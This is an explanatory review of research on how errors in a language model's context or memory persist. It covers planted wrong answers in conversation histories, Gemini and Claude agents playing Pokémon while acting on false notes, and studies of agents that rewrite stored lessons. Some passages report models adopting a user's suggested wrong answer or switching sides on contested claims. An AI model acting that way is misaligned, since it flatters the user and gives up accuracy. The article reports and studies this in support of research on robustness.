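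Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better, and Gemma3-12B kept going longer with shorter windows. This approach suits a running total because the model needs only the last total and the new word. But if the last total is wrong, the error persists, and the model can no longer see the earlier words it would need to recalculate the total.

Huang and colleagues found that in real conversations, keeping only the latest exchange, or reducing each old reply to one sentence, often gave answers as good as the full history did, with about an eighth of the context.

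Switching on reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, which were then about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right answer instead of continuing the existing text. The system also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh, and its written reasoning didn't refer back to its old answers. Gemma3 models that were only prompted to work step by step still did worse when their history contained errors.

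Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Under the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

### When the error is a whole solution

A model can fairly easily ignore a bare number if it can recalculate it, but a worked solution may have more influence. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and had them check each one before writing their own. On competition maths, the scores of most of the openly available models fell by 10% to 20%, and some fell much more. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on hard problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. On the same problems, GPT-5 fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Google's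 Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%.

Even when told that the solution was wrong, the models performed below their normal level. Cheng and colleagues investigated why by comparing the structure of answers in the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. The models' new attempts resembled the wrong solution more closely than attempts made from scratch did, so the models were reusing parts of an approach they had reason to reject. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own work, its accuracy gradually declined, while a majority vote over independent attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

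Reasoning models therefore don't always escape their history, and Laban and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models did no better than others on split requests. But many planted errors do no lasting damage. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, changed one step and made the model continue from there. The model still reached the right answer in 72% of cases, openly correcting the error in 27% and not mentioning it in 45%. A simpler, rule-based scoring of the same test gave 43% wrong answers instead of 28%, so estimates of how often errors spread depend a good deal on the scoring method.

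### Asking the same question again

In the running-total task, every turn brings a new word. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) instead tests what happens when the user asks about the same problem and the conversation already contains a wrong answer. In one version, the user suggests the wrong answer ("I think the correct answer is ..."). In the other, the assistant appears to have given it in earlier turns without anyone objecting.

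The mathematics test consisted of 43 questions about the positions and intersections of shapes. The scores are percentages.

| Model | No planted error | Assistant's error, two turns | User's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |

The three models lost an average of 38% of their original score, or about 21 percentage points. GPT-4.1 lost more than 60% in both versions, while Sonnet 4.6, the newest, lost 6% when the error was the assistant's and 19% when it was the user's. All three now have successors, so the average is a poor guide to current models.

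Sonnet was much easier to sway when there was no right answer. Nam and colleagues asked the models to say yes or no to controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to monitor their staff. Sonnet departed from its usual answer 4% of the time. When the conversation showed it taking the opposite side in earlier turns, this rose to 40%, the largest change among the three models.

In coding, the models lost 40% on average, with losses of 36% after five turns of assistant errors and 45% after a wrong suggestion from the user. The researchers tested each model on 50 problems it had failed on its first attempt and planted its most common mistake. The result therefore applies to problems the model already found hard, and the loss could be quite different on code it would normally get right.

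Nam and colleagues then varied the number of planted mistakes, using three small open models and six multiple-choice benchmarks. A single wrong answer from the assistant lowered the models' average scores by 10% to 41%. When the same answer appeared five times, the scores fell by 24% to 62%, so the four repetitions removed a further 14% to 21% of the original score.

The models mostly copied the planted answer. In a test of seven small models on hard science questions, it made up at least 75% of their wrong choices once it had appeared ten times. Guessing among the three wrong options would have produced it about a third of the time. The researchers picked the planted answer at random, so it was usually no more tempting than the other wrong options. Here the same mistake persists, whereas the running total measures whether old mistakes lead to different ones.

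Nam and colleagues conclude that being good at a problem gives a model little protection against an error planted in its own record. Their data support this for GPT-4.1, whose accuracy on each question with the error was almost unrelated to its accuracy without it (a correlation of 0.13). The correlations for Sonnet and Gemini were 0.52 and 0.73, so these models still tended to do best on the questions they answered most accurately without the error.

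### Training on planted errors

One remedy for models that follow mistakes in their context is to put mistakes in the training prompts and reward the model for answering correctly anyway. Nam and colleagues trained three small models this way and compared them with models given the same reinforcement learning on clean prompts. On tests with planted errors, the models trained on prompts with mistakes scored 43% higher when the errors were the assistant's and 60% higher when they were the user's.

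The results behind these averages vary widely. With three assistant errors in the context, Gemma-2-2B improved from 24.8% to 62.8% on social reasoning, while Qwen3-4B stayed at about 58.5% on logical reasoning. Training on clean prompts sometimes lowered scores. When the user suggested a wrong answer to school science questions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 71.6% before training, 14.4% after reinforcement learning on clean prompts, and 91.5% after training with planted errors.

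The benefit mostly disappeared when the mistakes were the models' own. Nam and colleagues let the models try each question three times without feedback, and the models could see their earlier answers. Those trained on planted errors finished within two points of the others in five of six comparisons. Models tend to make mistakes on questions they can't solve, and learning to disregard an old answer doesn't give them a better one.

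Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to check a draft, reuse it if it was right and start again if it was wrong. The training raised the model's score with a wrong draft in its context from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, but by only 2 to 7 points on three other sets. The model still scored lower than it did without a draft, and it became worse at using correct drafts.

### Which part of the work suffers

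In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) used a 400-step ledger task to score how well a model read new input separately from how well it kept track of information it was carrying forward. A single score for each turn can't show which of the two failed. For each new record, the model writes how many records it has seen, copies a code in capitals and adds two numbers. If it has seen the code before, it has to report a duplicate instead. Serval ran the task 20 times with Qwen3-8B, a small model, with reasoning switched off.

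Without planted errors, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, and its copying and adding stayed roughly as accurate as at the start. But its risk of an error in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it, because the model missed repeats of codes from long ago and mistook new codes for old ones. The rise remained when Serval counted only the steps with no earlier error of any kind, so self-conditioning is probably not the whole explanation, although that count included only five late errors.

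Serval then planted an error around step 100 by entering the model's latest line into its history with a count that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. Its count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later, so the error persisted without growing or shrinking. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in every run.

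Irrelevant text did similar damage. When Serval put a block of it before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, and on one of the two computers used, 63% of all lines had a wrong count. Even with a history full of wrong counts, the model's copying and adding showed no clear decline, though the data can't rule out a moderate one. In this task, the harm was concentrated in the one value the model had to carry forward from its own previous line.

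A reminder before every message protected the count from the irrelevant text in all 20 runs. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder, the count failed in 19. Serval also tried giving the reminder only once, as an exact correction just after the first counting error. Most users also correct a mistake only once. Of the 15 runs in which an error occurred, the count never recovered in five, recovered and stayed right in four, and recovered but later went wrong again in another four. In the remaining two, it recovered only briefly or too close to the end to tell.

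## Pokémon-playing agents that believed their own notes

Researchers planted the errors described in the last section, so they knew where to find them. Agents on long tasks also write errors of their own into their notes, and since early 2025 anyone has been able to watch this happen on live streams of language models playing Pokémon.

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s. The player crosses a map of towns, caves and buildings, wins eight badges and then beats a final series of opponents, which takes a person about 25 hours. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, built *Claude Plays Pokémon* to see how Claude handles work over a very long period, as he explained in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, followed with *Gemini Plays Pokémon*, which used Google's Gemini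 2.5 Pro. Gemini first finished the game after 813 hours, and Claude finished after more than a year and several new models.

### What the agents had instead of a memory

Each project wraps the model in software called a *harness*. At every turn, the harness sends the model a screenshot and some data read directly from the game, and the model chooses which buttons to press. A full game takes tens of thousands of turns, far more than fit in the context, so the agent must rely on shorter texts it has written about earlier turns.

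*Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report by the Gemini Team at Google, described Zhang's setup. After every 100 turns, Gemini wrote a summary, which replaced the messages it covered. After every 1,000 turns, it condensed the summaries again. It also kept a list of three main goals and several others for things like exploration and contingency plans. Every 25 turns, a second copy of the model, Guidance Gemini, read the same context and criticised the play. Claude's harness also had a critic and periodic summaries, and Claude kept a knowledge base of note files as well.

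Gemini also had a map, which the harness filled in from the game's own data as Gemini explored, so any wall on the map was real. Nothing similar checked the goals and summaries against the game.

### The hunt for TEA

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini had evidently learned about the remakes in training. Several times it concluded that it needed the TEA, and it spent "many, many hours" looking for the item or trying to hand it over.

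The Gemini Team calls the general problem *context poisoning*. False statements about the game get into several parts of the context at once, such as the goals and the summary, and can take a very long time to undo. Until then, the agent pursues impossible or irrelevant goals. For example, one plan Gemini produced was to enter and leave a house to try to get a guard blocking the entrance to move.

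Context poisoning could also lead to what viewers called the black-out strategy. When all of a player's Pokémon faint, the player "blacks out", loses half of their money and wakes up at the nearest Pokémon Center. Gemini sometimes lost on purpose to leave a place it could have walked out of. This plan is hard to correct partly because it is reasonable if the agent believes there is no other way out, and partly because blacking out does move the player, so the plan appears to work.

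### How one guess becomes several pieces of evidence

Google described the result of the TEA error but not each step that led to it. The harness's design suggests how the error could have spread.

Gemini meets the guard and, drawing on the remakes, adds "get the TEA" to its list of goals. At the next turn it reads the goal, which isn't marked as a guess. It searches a building and finds nothing. When the 100 turns are up, it writes a summary such as "looked for the TEA, not found yet", and the guard's words drop out of the context. The failed search was evidence that there is no TEA, but the summary records it as unfinished work. When the summaries are condensed, the TEA will probably stay in, because so many of them mention it.

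Guidance Gemini was supposed to catch such errors, but it read the same summaries and had learned from the same training data, so its second opinion was worth much less than an independent one. Zhang's information page for the stream, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), warned that the critic's "walkthrough" came from the model's training and was often wrong. The Gemini Team lists this critic among the causes of the fixations.

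A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the damage. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the TEA exists, or 80%. If the TEA exists, a search of one area has an even chance of missing it. Each failed search should then halve the odds, leaving them at 1 to 2, or 33%, after three failures. But suppose the agent finds the TEA mentioned in its goals, its summary and the critic's advice, and treats each mention as an observation that is twice as likely if the TEA is real. That multiplies the odds by eight and returns the agent to 80%, even though all three searches found nothing. The mentions should not have changed the odds, because the same guess would have produced them whether or not the TEA existed.

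When an agent mistakes its own output for evidence, the mistake does more harm here than in a chat, because the summary keeps the agent's conclusions and deletes the original observations. In a chat, the user's correct message is still there.

Gemini did better when its failures were obvious than when it was searching for something that didn't exist, because such a search never fails as clearly. On the Cycling Road, a quirk of the harness trapped it on a tile that it couldn't walk off. It spent four hours trying different ways to escape, each of which visibly left it in the same place, and finally used a move that flies the player to another town.

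Clearing the summaries would not have fully solved the TEA hunt, because the guess came from the model's weights and the model could make it again after a fresh start. So for the second run, Zhang told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. The Gemini Team thinks this worked at least partly, since the second run avoided several confusions with other Pokémon games, but it may also have kept Gemini from using helpful knowledge at a few critical places.

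### Claude's knowledge base

The project abandoned an early run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and started again because of errors in Claude's notes. According to a viewer who followed the stream, the knowledge base had filled almost entirely with false claims about how far Claude had got and how to get further, and Claude kept exploring the southern wall of one city.

In the next run, Claude had to cross a cave called Mt. Moon to reach Cerulean City. The game calls the path on both sides of the mountain Route 4. Claude knew that Route 4 led to Cerulean and concluded that it could get there from the near side. Whenever it made progress towards the cave's real exit, it blacked out on purpose to return to the entrance and look for a path that didn't exist. Claude reached Cerulean after 69 hours around Mt. Moon, once its critic had recognised the loop and Claude had decided to go through the cave. The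 same viewer had put its chances of seeing through the mistake at practically zero. Unlike Guidance Gemini in the TEA hunt, this critic could help just by noticing the repetition, without knowing where the exit was.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also ignore notes that were right. It wrote that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed" there was no way through a certain wall, then kept trying to get through it. It seemed drawn to the places its notes mentioned most often, even though those are usually the least useful places to revisit when exploring.

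Later models wrote better notes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the memory files of two models after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files, mostly records of what characters in the game had said, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. It was still in the second town. Claude Opus 4.6 had earned three badges, and it had 10 files sorted into folders and a list of lessons from its own failures. One lesson gives the position of a wall, the stretch of it that Claude had tested, and the step when Claude wrote the note. The note could still be wrong, but a later reader can see what it was based on and test it again.

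Better notes helped Claude recover from other mistakes. Opus 4.5 left the Safari Zone, a large park, without an item it would need much later to push boulders. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up*, written 230,000 steps into the run, reports that Claude realised what was missing, went back and got it quickly. A mistake like that would have stopped many earlier models for good.

They also made Claude more dependent on what the notes contained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet only occasionally read its notes, whereas Opus 4.5 read and followed them. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that a single wrong assumption in one of these notes "can crater progress for days". The worst stretch came in a mansion full of switches and barriers, where Opus 4.5 kept making mistakes and writing them down. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* reports that it needed 112,000 steps to find the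 key. A viewer's comment there describes the opposite failure in Opus 4.6, which noted what one kind of floor switch looked like, used the note to solve later puzzles, and then deleted it while tidying its memory.

Leaving a problem and returning to it later sometimes helped. Opus 4.5 spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling a gym, one of the buildings where players win badges, without noticing that it could cut down a tree to get in. It gave up and played another part of the game, and when it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost at once. Something similar happened to Opus 4.7 with a locked door that it had mistaken for a conveyor belt. By the time each model returned, the record of its failed attempts had long since left the context, so both cases look a little like a fresh start. But these are only two anecdotes, and a model that looks at a screen often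 enough may eventually see it correctly by chance.

### Half the time, but what had changed?

Gemini's second completed run took 406.5 hours, exactly half as long as the first. This isn't a clean measure of how much better the model had become at keeping an accurate record, because Zhang was still building the harness during the first run. He added a path-finding tool partway through, and a tool for boulder puzzles after Gemini had solved two of the four in one cave and slowed down on the rest. He told Gemini that it had to speak to a particular character twice. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* records that he also edited the prompt to discourage planning routes between floors, because he had noticed that this led to hallucinations.

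Zhang kept the harness fixed during the second run and didn't intervene, but he used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and added the newcomer instruction. Because the model, tools and prompt had all changed, and there was only one run of each kind, the 406.5 hours saved can't be divided among the changes. Zhang asked people not to treat the project as a benchmark.

Claude's harness was simpler and changed less, but it did change. Opus 4.7 finally won Pokémon Red in May 2026 with two new tools, one for zooming in on the screen and one for storing screenshots, and it could press more buttons in one step. Hershey had meanwhile removed the critic and some of the hints, which would have made the game harder. Nobody reran the older models with the new harness. Opus 4.7 was also lucky that none of its Pokémon could learn Dig, which earlier Claudes had used to escape from caves, losing their progress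 each time.

Some comparisons isolate the model better. The Gemini Team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller 2.5 Flash in the same harness, and Pro got through the game much faster. Zhang later compared Gemini 3 Pro with 2.5 Pro in a longer game, Pokémon Crystal. Gemini 3 Pro had finished when 2.5 Pro had four of the game's 16 badges, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. These comparisons show that better models play better, but not whether this is because they are less easily misled by their own notes. Poor vision was at least as big a problem for Claude. Opus 4.5 spent weeks in one building partly because it was convinced that items on the floor were worthless, and partly because it often didn't see the one it needed.

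Public runs like these are good evidence that an agent can write down a false belief and act on it for days, and that it can sometimes recover without outside help. They can't show how often either happens, because viewers remember the spectacular failures and write-ups are unlikely to mention a false note that the agent corrected after ten minutes. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* estimates that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs, which would have taken perhaps a year at the speed agents then played.

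A smaller experiment would be enough to measure the effect of a note. An emulator can save the game at any moment, so researchers could restore the same position many times and include the false line in only half of the runs. This would resemble what Li and colleagues did with single replies in a conversation. Controlled studies of agents' long-term memory exist, and *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites one in which an agent could become trapped by errors it had written into its own memory.

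### Telling the agent that its notes are guesses

Newer models need much less support. Gemini has since won with progressively weaker harnesses, and Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, with no map, navigation aids or extra game data. Anthropic didn't publish the number of steps or attempts. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes an independent attempt in July 2026 with a harness of about 800 lines of code. Fable 5 saw only the screen, its own notes and a summary of its history that it rewrote every 20 turns. Winning the first badge took 1,785 turns and cost $65.40.

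The instructions for that run included the warning "Your notes are your own past guesses, not ground truth." If the model read in its notes that the game had frozen or the player was stuck, it was to treat this as a hypothesis, look at the screen again and try something. The developer had added the rule after an earlier run in which a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and then trusted that line over the live screen for more than 1,800 turns.

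Fable 5 didn't get stuck like this. Early on it bumped into a ledge, found the gap beside it and noted that ledges can only be crossed downwards. It had no further trouble with them. But it had the warning throughout the run, so we can't tell whether it needed it. The run also stopped at 2,000 turns, on the road to Mt. Moon, before Fable 5 reached the caves and large buildings where earlier models' notes had gone wrong. In Anthropic's own run, Fable 5 must have got through those places, so it either recovered from any false notes it made there or progressed despite them.

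Fable 5 also had instructions not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, much like those Zhang had given Gemini, but it relied on its memory anyway. At turn 78, before its rival had chosen a Pokémon, it wrote that the rival was about to choose Charmander. This time the memory was of the right game, and FireRed is one of the two versions in which the guard wants TEA.

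## Agents that rewrite their own lessons

A Pokémon agent's notes serve a single game, but other agents keep a memory that carries over from one task to the next. An attempt to book a flight today can help with another next month. The network's weights stay the same, and all the learning is in text that the agent retrieves and reads before it starts work.

Some of this text consists of *episodes*, each recording a single attempt at a task, including what the agent did and saw and how the attempt turned out. The rest consists of *lessons*, general statements that a model has drawn from episodes, such as "pick up the egg before you try to heat it". Lessons are short and can help with tasks unlike any in the stored episodes. But the model that writes a lesson has to decide which details of an episode mattered, and it can choose the wrong ones. Many systems keep rewriting old lessons as new episodes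 come in. Researchers call this *consolidation*, after the term for how human memories stabilize.

### Agents copy the examples they retrieve

Errors can spread through an agent's memory even when it stores past episodes without rewriting them. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents. The first writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, the second plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and the third identifies attacks on networked devices. Before each task, the agent looks up one to four similar past tasks to use as worked examples. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

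The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following*. The correlation alone proves little, since similar tasks tend to have similar right answers. In a more direct test, they replaced the old outputs in the driving agent's examples with the correct paths. The agent immediately drove better. When it stored every attempt, its lead over the uncorrected version grew during the run.

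This resembles the Pólya urn because retrieving a wrong record tends to produce another wrong record, which the agent then stores too. The remedy is to store records selectively. The patient-records agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly when it kept only its starting examples, 13.0% when it stored every attempt, and 38.9% when it stored only the attempts that matched the right answer. Under the same three policies, the driving agent's success rate was 40.5%, 32.5% and 50.9%, while the network agent's hardly changed.

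Deleting records that had led to poor results when reused also helped, raising the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. That test checked each attempt against the right answer, as a stand-in for human review. When a language model did the checking, the same kind of deletion lowered the agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model threw out good examples.

Xiong and colleagues report that selectively adding and deleting records beats storing everything by an average of 10 percentage points. In their tables, the version that also removes rarely used records leads by about 17 points when correct answers are used for judging, but by only 4 or 5 points when a language model is the judge. An agent that knew the correct answers would need a memory less, so the smaller figure is probably closer to what an unsupervised agent would gain.

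### Nineteen puzzles

Consolidation should get more out of the same episodes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using error-free episodes to make it an easy test for consolidation.

The puzzles were in the style of ARC-AGI, a test in which a model sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule in each puzzle selected certain shapes, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, and changed them, for example by recolouring or shifting them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. It then wrote lessons from correct solutions to the same 19 puzzles and tried the puzzles again with the lessons in its context.

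When GPT-5.4 saw all the solutions together and wrote its lessons in one pass, it still solved at least 18 of the 19. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved only 10, although it had built its memory from the answers. (The paper's abstract says that the model failed on 54% of the puzzles, but 54% is roughly its accuracy. The main text puts the failures at 46%, and nine out of 19 is 47%.)

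This comes close to a fresh-start test, so the episodes themselves can't explain the difference.

Ten repeats of the experiment gave a less dramatic result. GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0% with lessons written in one pass and 55.8% with lessons updated puzzle by puzzle. Updating was still clearly worse, but the single pass no longer looked harmless. Some of the original fall from 100% was probably luck, because GPT-5.4 doesn't solve such puzzles every time. Zhang and colleagues also collected 33 puzzles that it solved in at least half of its attempts without memory. It averaged only 58.5% on those, and 38.5% after ten rounds of consolidation. That 20-point loss is a better measure of the damage than the fall from 100%.

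After only the first round, GPT-5.4's average on the 33 puzzles had barely moved, at 55.1%, but it now failed 11 of them in all ten runs. It must therefore have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons had made it more reliable on most of the puzzles but had also made it fail a third of them every time.

### A gain, then a decline

Newer models that manage their own memory also tend to improve and then get worse. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them a general-purpose coding agent that could freely inspect, revise and delete what it had stored. They tested each model on 50 puzzles at various points over 400 steps. The scores are percentages.

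| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Each puzzle is worth two points, so GPT-5.5 gained one puzzle and later lost six. Some decline from the best score would appear even if the memory never got worse, because the best score is the highest of several noisy measurements. Comparing the last column with the first avoids this problem and gives a more mixed result. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below where they started, GLM 5.2 ended level, and Sonnet 5 was still 8 points ahead.

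The same caution applies to the finding that seven published memory systems all dropped from their peak in at least one setting, since the drops ranged from zero to 50 points. Other declines are too large to be noise. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one system that turns past purchases into reusable workflows scored 0.64 after 8 examples but 0.20 after 128, the same as the agent scored with no memory.

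A long context isn't the cause. Zhang and colleagues padded the puzzle prompts to about 790,000 tokens with other problems, and accuracy fell by less than 4 points.

### What rewriting does to a lesson

One lesson from the puzzle experiments, for puzzles with two input grids, is to paint every shape in the left grid a single colour, copy the right grid unchanged and join the two side by side. This was correct for the puzzle it came from, but other puzzles with the same layout require shifting or mirroring the shapes. If the lesson loses its description of when to use it, the solver will paint shapes that it should move.

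Zhang and colleagues propose three ways that consolidation produces such lessons. First, the model may combine episodes that don't belong together. When it had to consolidate eight new puzzles at every step, it routinely merged different kinds, but when it was free to keep whole episodes, it eventually told all six kinds apart. Second, a rewritten lesson may lose the conditions under which it applies and interfere with similar tasks. In a simulation of household chores, lessons from one chore misled the agent on a similar one that had an extra cleaning step. Third, if the model sees only one kind of puzzle for a while, its lessons come to fit those particular examples. After this happened, its scores held up on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variations.

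A single bad lesson can do measurable harm. One of the WebShop workflows made the agent keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something. Removing that workflow alone raised the agent's success rate.

Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or change when it added lessons from each new puzzle, to find out which part of an update causes the damage. The scores are again percentages, measured after 400 puzzles.

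| How the memory changes | Score |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6 |
| Rewrites old lessons freely | 43.2 |
| Adds lessons, sees the old ones, can't change them | 50.0 |
| Adds and deletes lessons, can't rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Keeps the correct solutions themselves | 76.6 |

The paper names rewriting as the most damaging step, but the table supports this only weakly. With free rewriting, the score varied by about 7 points from run to run, so the difference between 43.2 and 50.0 could be chance. Hiding the old lessons raised the score by 20 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. This gain suggests that an early lesson influences how the model reads the next puzzle, which is path dependence in the strict sense. Even with the old lessons hidden, the score stayed below that of the plain solutions, so the model lost some information when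 it first summarised them.

Hiding the old lessons isn't a practical remedy, though. When GPT-5.4 handled eight puzzles per update, it did no better without seeing the old lessons, and it wrote so many duplicate lessons that the memory outgrew the model's context window.

In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) traced individual claims through a memory that a small model rewrote after every action. In one episode, the memory listed the agent as being in the bathroom and a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next version of the memory had the right room but kept the claim about the pot, and later versions repeated it through several more observations of an empty pot. The claim eventually became vague and disappeared, but the memory never recorded that the pot was empty. Meanwhile, the recorded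 room became wrong again. This is a single episode that Choi and colleagues picked out afterwards, so it can't show how common such errors are, but it does show that an update can include part of an observation and leave out the rest.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to recover from a damaged memory by having a program search for better instructions for the solver. The score rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best instructions were to treat a stored strategy "only as a tentative hint, not a correct rule", much like the warning in the Pokémon run with Fable 5. So the score improved because the solver relied less on the memory, and the lessons were as bad as before.

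### When a deleted rule comes back

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) argue in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that when one bad workflow makes an agent worse at shopping, finding and deleting that workflow may not be enough to fix the problem.

Suppose an agent's memory contains the rule "look for the microwave in the cabinets first". The agent opens every cabinet, then finds the microwave on the counter and heats the egg. The record of this success goes into its memory, followed by others like it. Later, a model reads these records to find what the successful attempts have in common. They all begin with the cabinets, so it writes the rule down again. Deleting the original rule would not have prevented this, because the records it influenced would remain. Wang and colleagues call this process *error reproduction*.

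They break the risk into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the records behind a new lesson include one made under a faulty rule, α the chance that the new lesson is then faulty too, and η the chance that the system stores it. Then

P(a faulty lesson enters the memory) ≥ q · α · η.

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the product is 0.18, or nearly one chance in five each time the system writes a lesson. Deleting the old rule doesn't change the existing records, so q falls only as the agent adds records made without the rule. The inequality doesn't imply that errors must multiply, since discarding the affected records would bring q to zero, and recognising every faulty lesson would bring η to zero.

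Wang and colleagues propose a design, *Anti-Persistence*, that stores every attempt with its outcome but does not keep the lessons drawn from them. Before a new task, the system retrieves a few similar attempts and either shows them to the agent as they are or has a model turn them into advice. The advice may be a pattern of actions, a plan, or a list of mistakes to avoid, and the system chooses among these options by how well each has worked on similar tasks. It deletes the advice once the task is over.

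They compared this with three other memory designs and with an agent that had no memory. The tasks were text-based household chores, online shopping and school science experiments (the ScienceWorld benchmark). The agents ran on three openly available models and practised for ten rounds of 50 tasks. The researchers then tested them on new tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| What the memory keeps | Average of nine settings | Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld |
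|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6 | 9.4 | 44.2 |
| Records | 53.5 | 20.0 | 51.7 |
| Lessons | 49.0 | 18.9 | 46.7 |
| Records and lessons | 49.3 | 7.2 | 56.3 |
| Records, with temporary advice | 59.9 | 30.6 | 54.1 |

On average, every kind of memory was better than none, so stored lessons did help, despite what the paper's title suggests. But they helped less than the records they came from.

Gemma's result on ScienceWorld goes against the proposal, because keeping both records and lessons worked best there. The margin over temporary advice is only 2.2 points, which may be noise, since the score for temporary advice varied by about 6 points between runs. But keeping both also beat keeping records alone by 4.6 points. With Llama on the same benchmark, keeping both did worse than having no memory. Without memory, Gemma was the strongest of the three models, so it may write better lessons, or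 it may be better at ignoring bad ones. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

The most informative comparison changes only whether the system discards the advice after the task or stores it for later. On household chores, Llama succeeded in 54.7% of tasks when the system discarded the advice and 26.7% when the system stored it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a more capable model, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Discarding the advice also produced better results in both models' shopping tests.

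These results show that storing advice can hurt, but not that faulty lessons lead to more faulty lessons. Discarding advice could help simply because the agent no longer rereads bad lessons. To test whether faults pass from one lesson to the next, Wang and colleagues traced which stored lessons were in the agent's context when it made the records behind each new lesson. They marked a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved that lesson than on other tasks. In most of six settings, lessons with a harmful ancestor were harmful more often than lessons without one. The largest difference was 55 percentage points.

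This is only an association, as the paper acknowledges. The agent often fails at hard kinds of tasks, so a lesson about one of them will look harmful, and so will a new lesson drawn from those attempts. The paper also doesn't give the number of lessons in each group. As with the Pokémon notes, researchers could settle the matter by planting a false rule, later deleting it, and counting how often it came back.

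Wang and colleagues did plant false rules in another experiment, but only to measure their immediate effect. In a simulated set of phone apps, Qwen solved 23% of 30 tasks without any stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. The incorrect skills did little harm here, since the drop from 23% to 20% is a single task. The correct ones helped a good deal, which supports storing lessons if an agent can tell which ones are right.

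### Keep, discard or test

The simplest remedy is to keep the episodes and write no lessons. On household chores, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in 51.6% of tasks without memory, 75.3% with the best of three lesson-writing systems and 91.1% with a plain log of past attempts. The log contained a summary of each attempt, so it was not entirely raw, but the summaries were never merged or rewritten, so a mistake in one did not spread to the others. In the simulated phone apps, the log's advantage was smaller or absent, and lessons sometimes did slightly better.

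Zhang and colleagues' recommendation is consistent with Xiong and colleagues' finding that storing every attempt is harmful, because the stored episodes differed. The puzzle memory contained correct solutions, while the agents that stored everything also stored their failures and used them as examples. A log of attempts is good evidence about what happened, but it is a poor guide to what to do unless the agent knows which attempts worked.

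Letting the model decide when to consolidate its memories may not be a sufficient remedy. Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.4 choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate episodes. The model filled its memory with whole episodes, wrote few lessons, and generally did better than when it had to consolidate every time. But in a later set of ten runs per condition, free choice helped when the model saw one puzzle at a time (49.0% against 43.2%) and hurt when it saw eight (39.8% against 47.8%).

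Writing advice afresh for each task keeps some of the benefit of lessons. It need not require more calls to the model, since agents with temporary advice made about as many per task as agents with records alone. But an error in the advice still affects what the agent does, and the record of those actions goes into memory. The agent also has to work out the same good advice each time.

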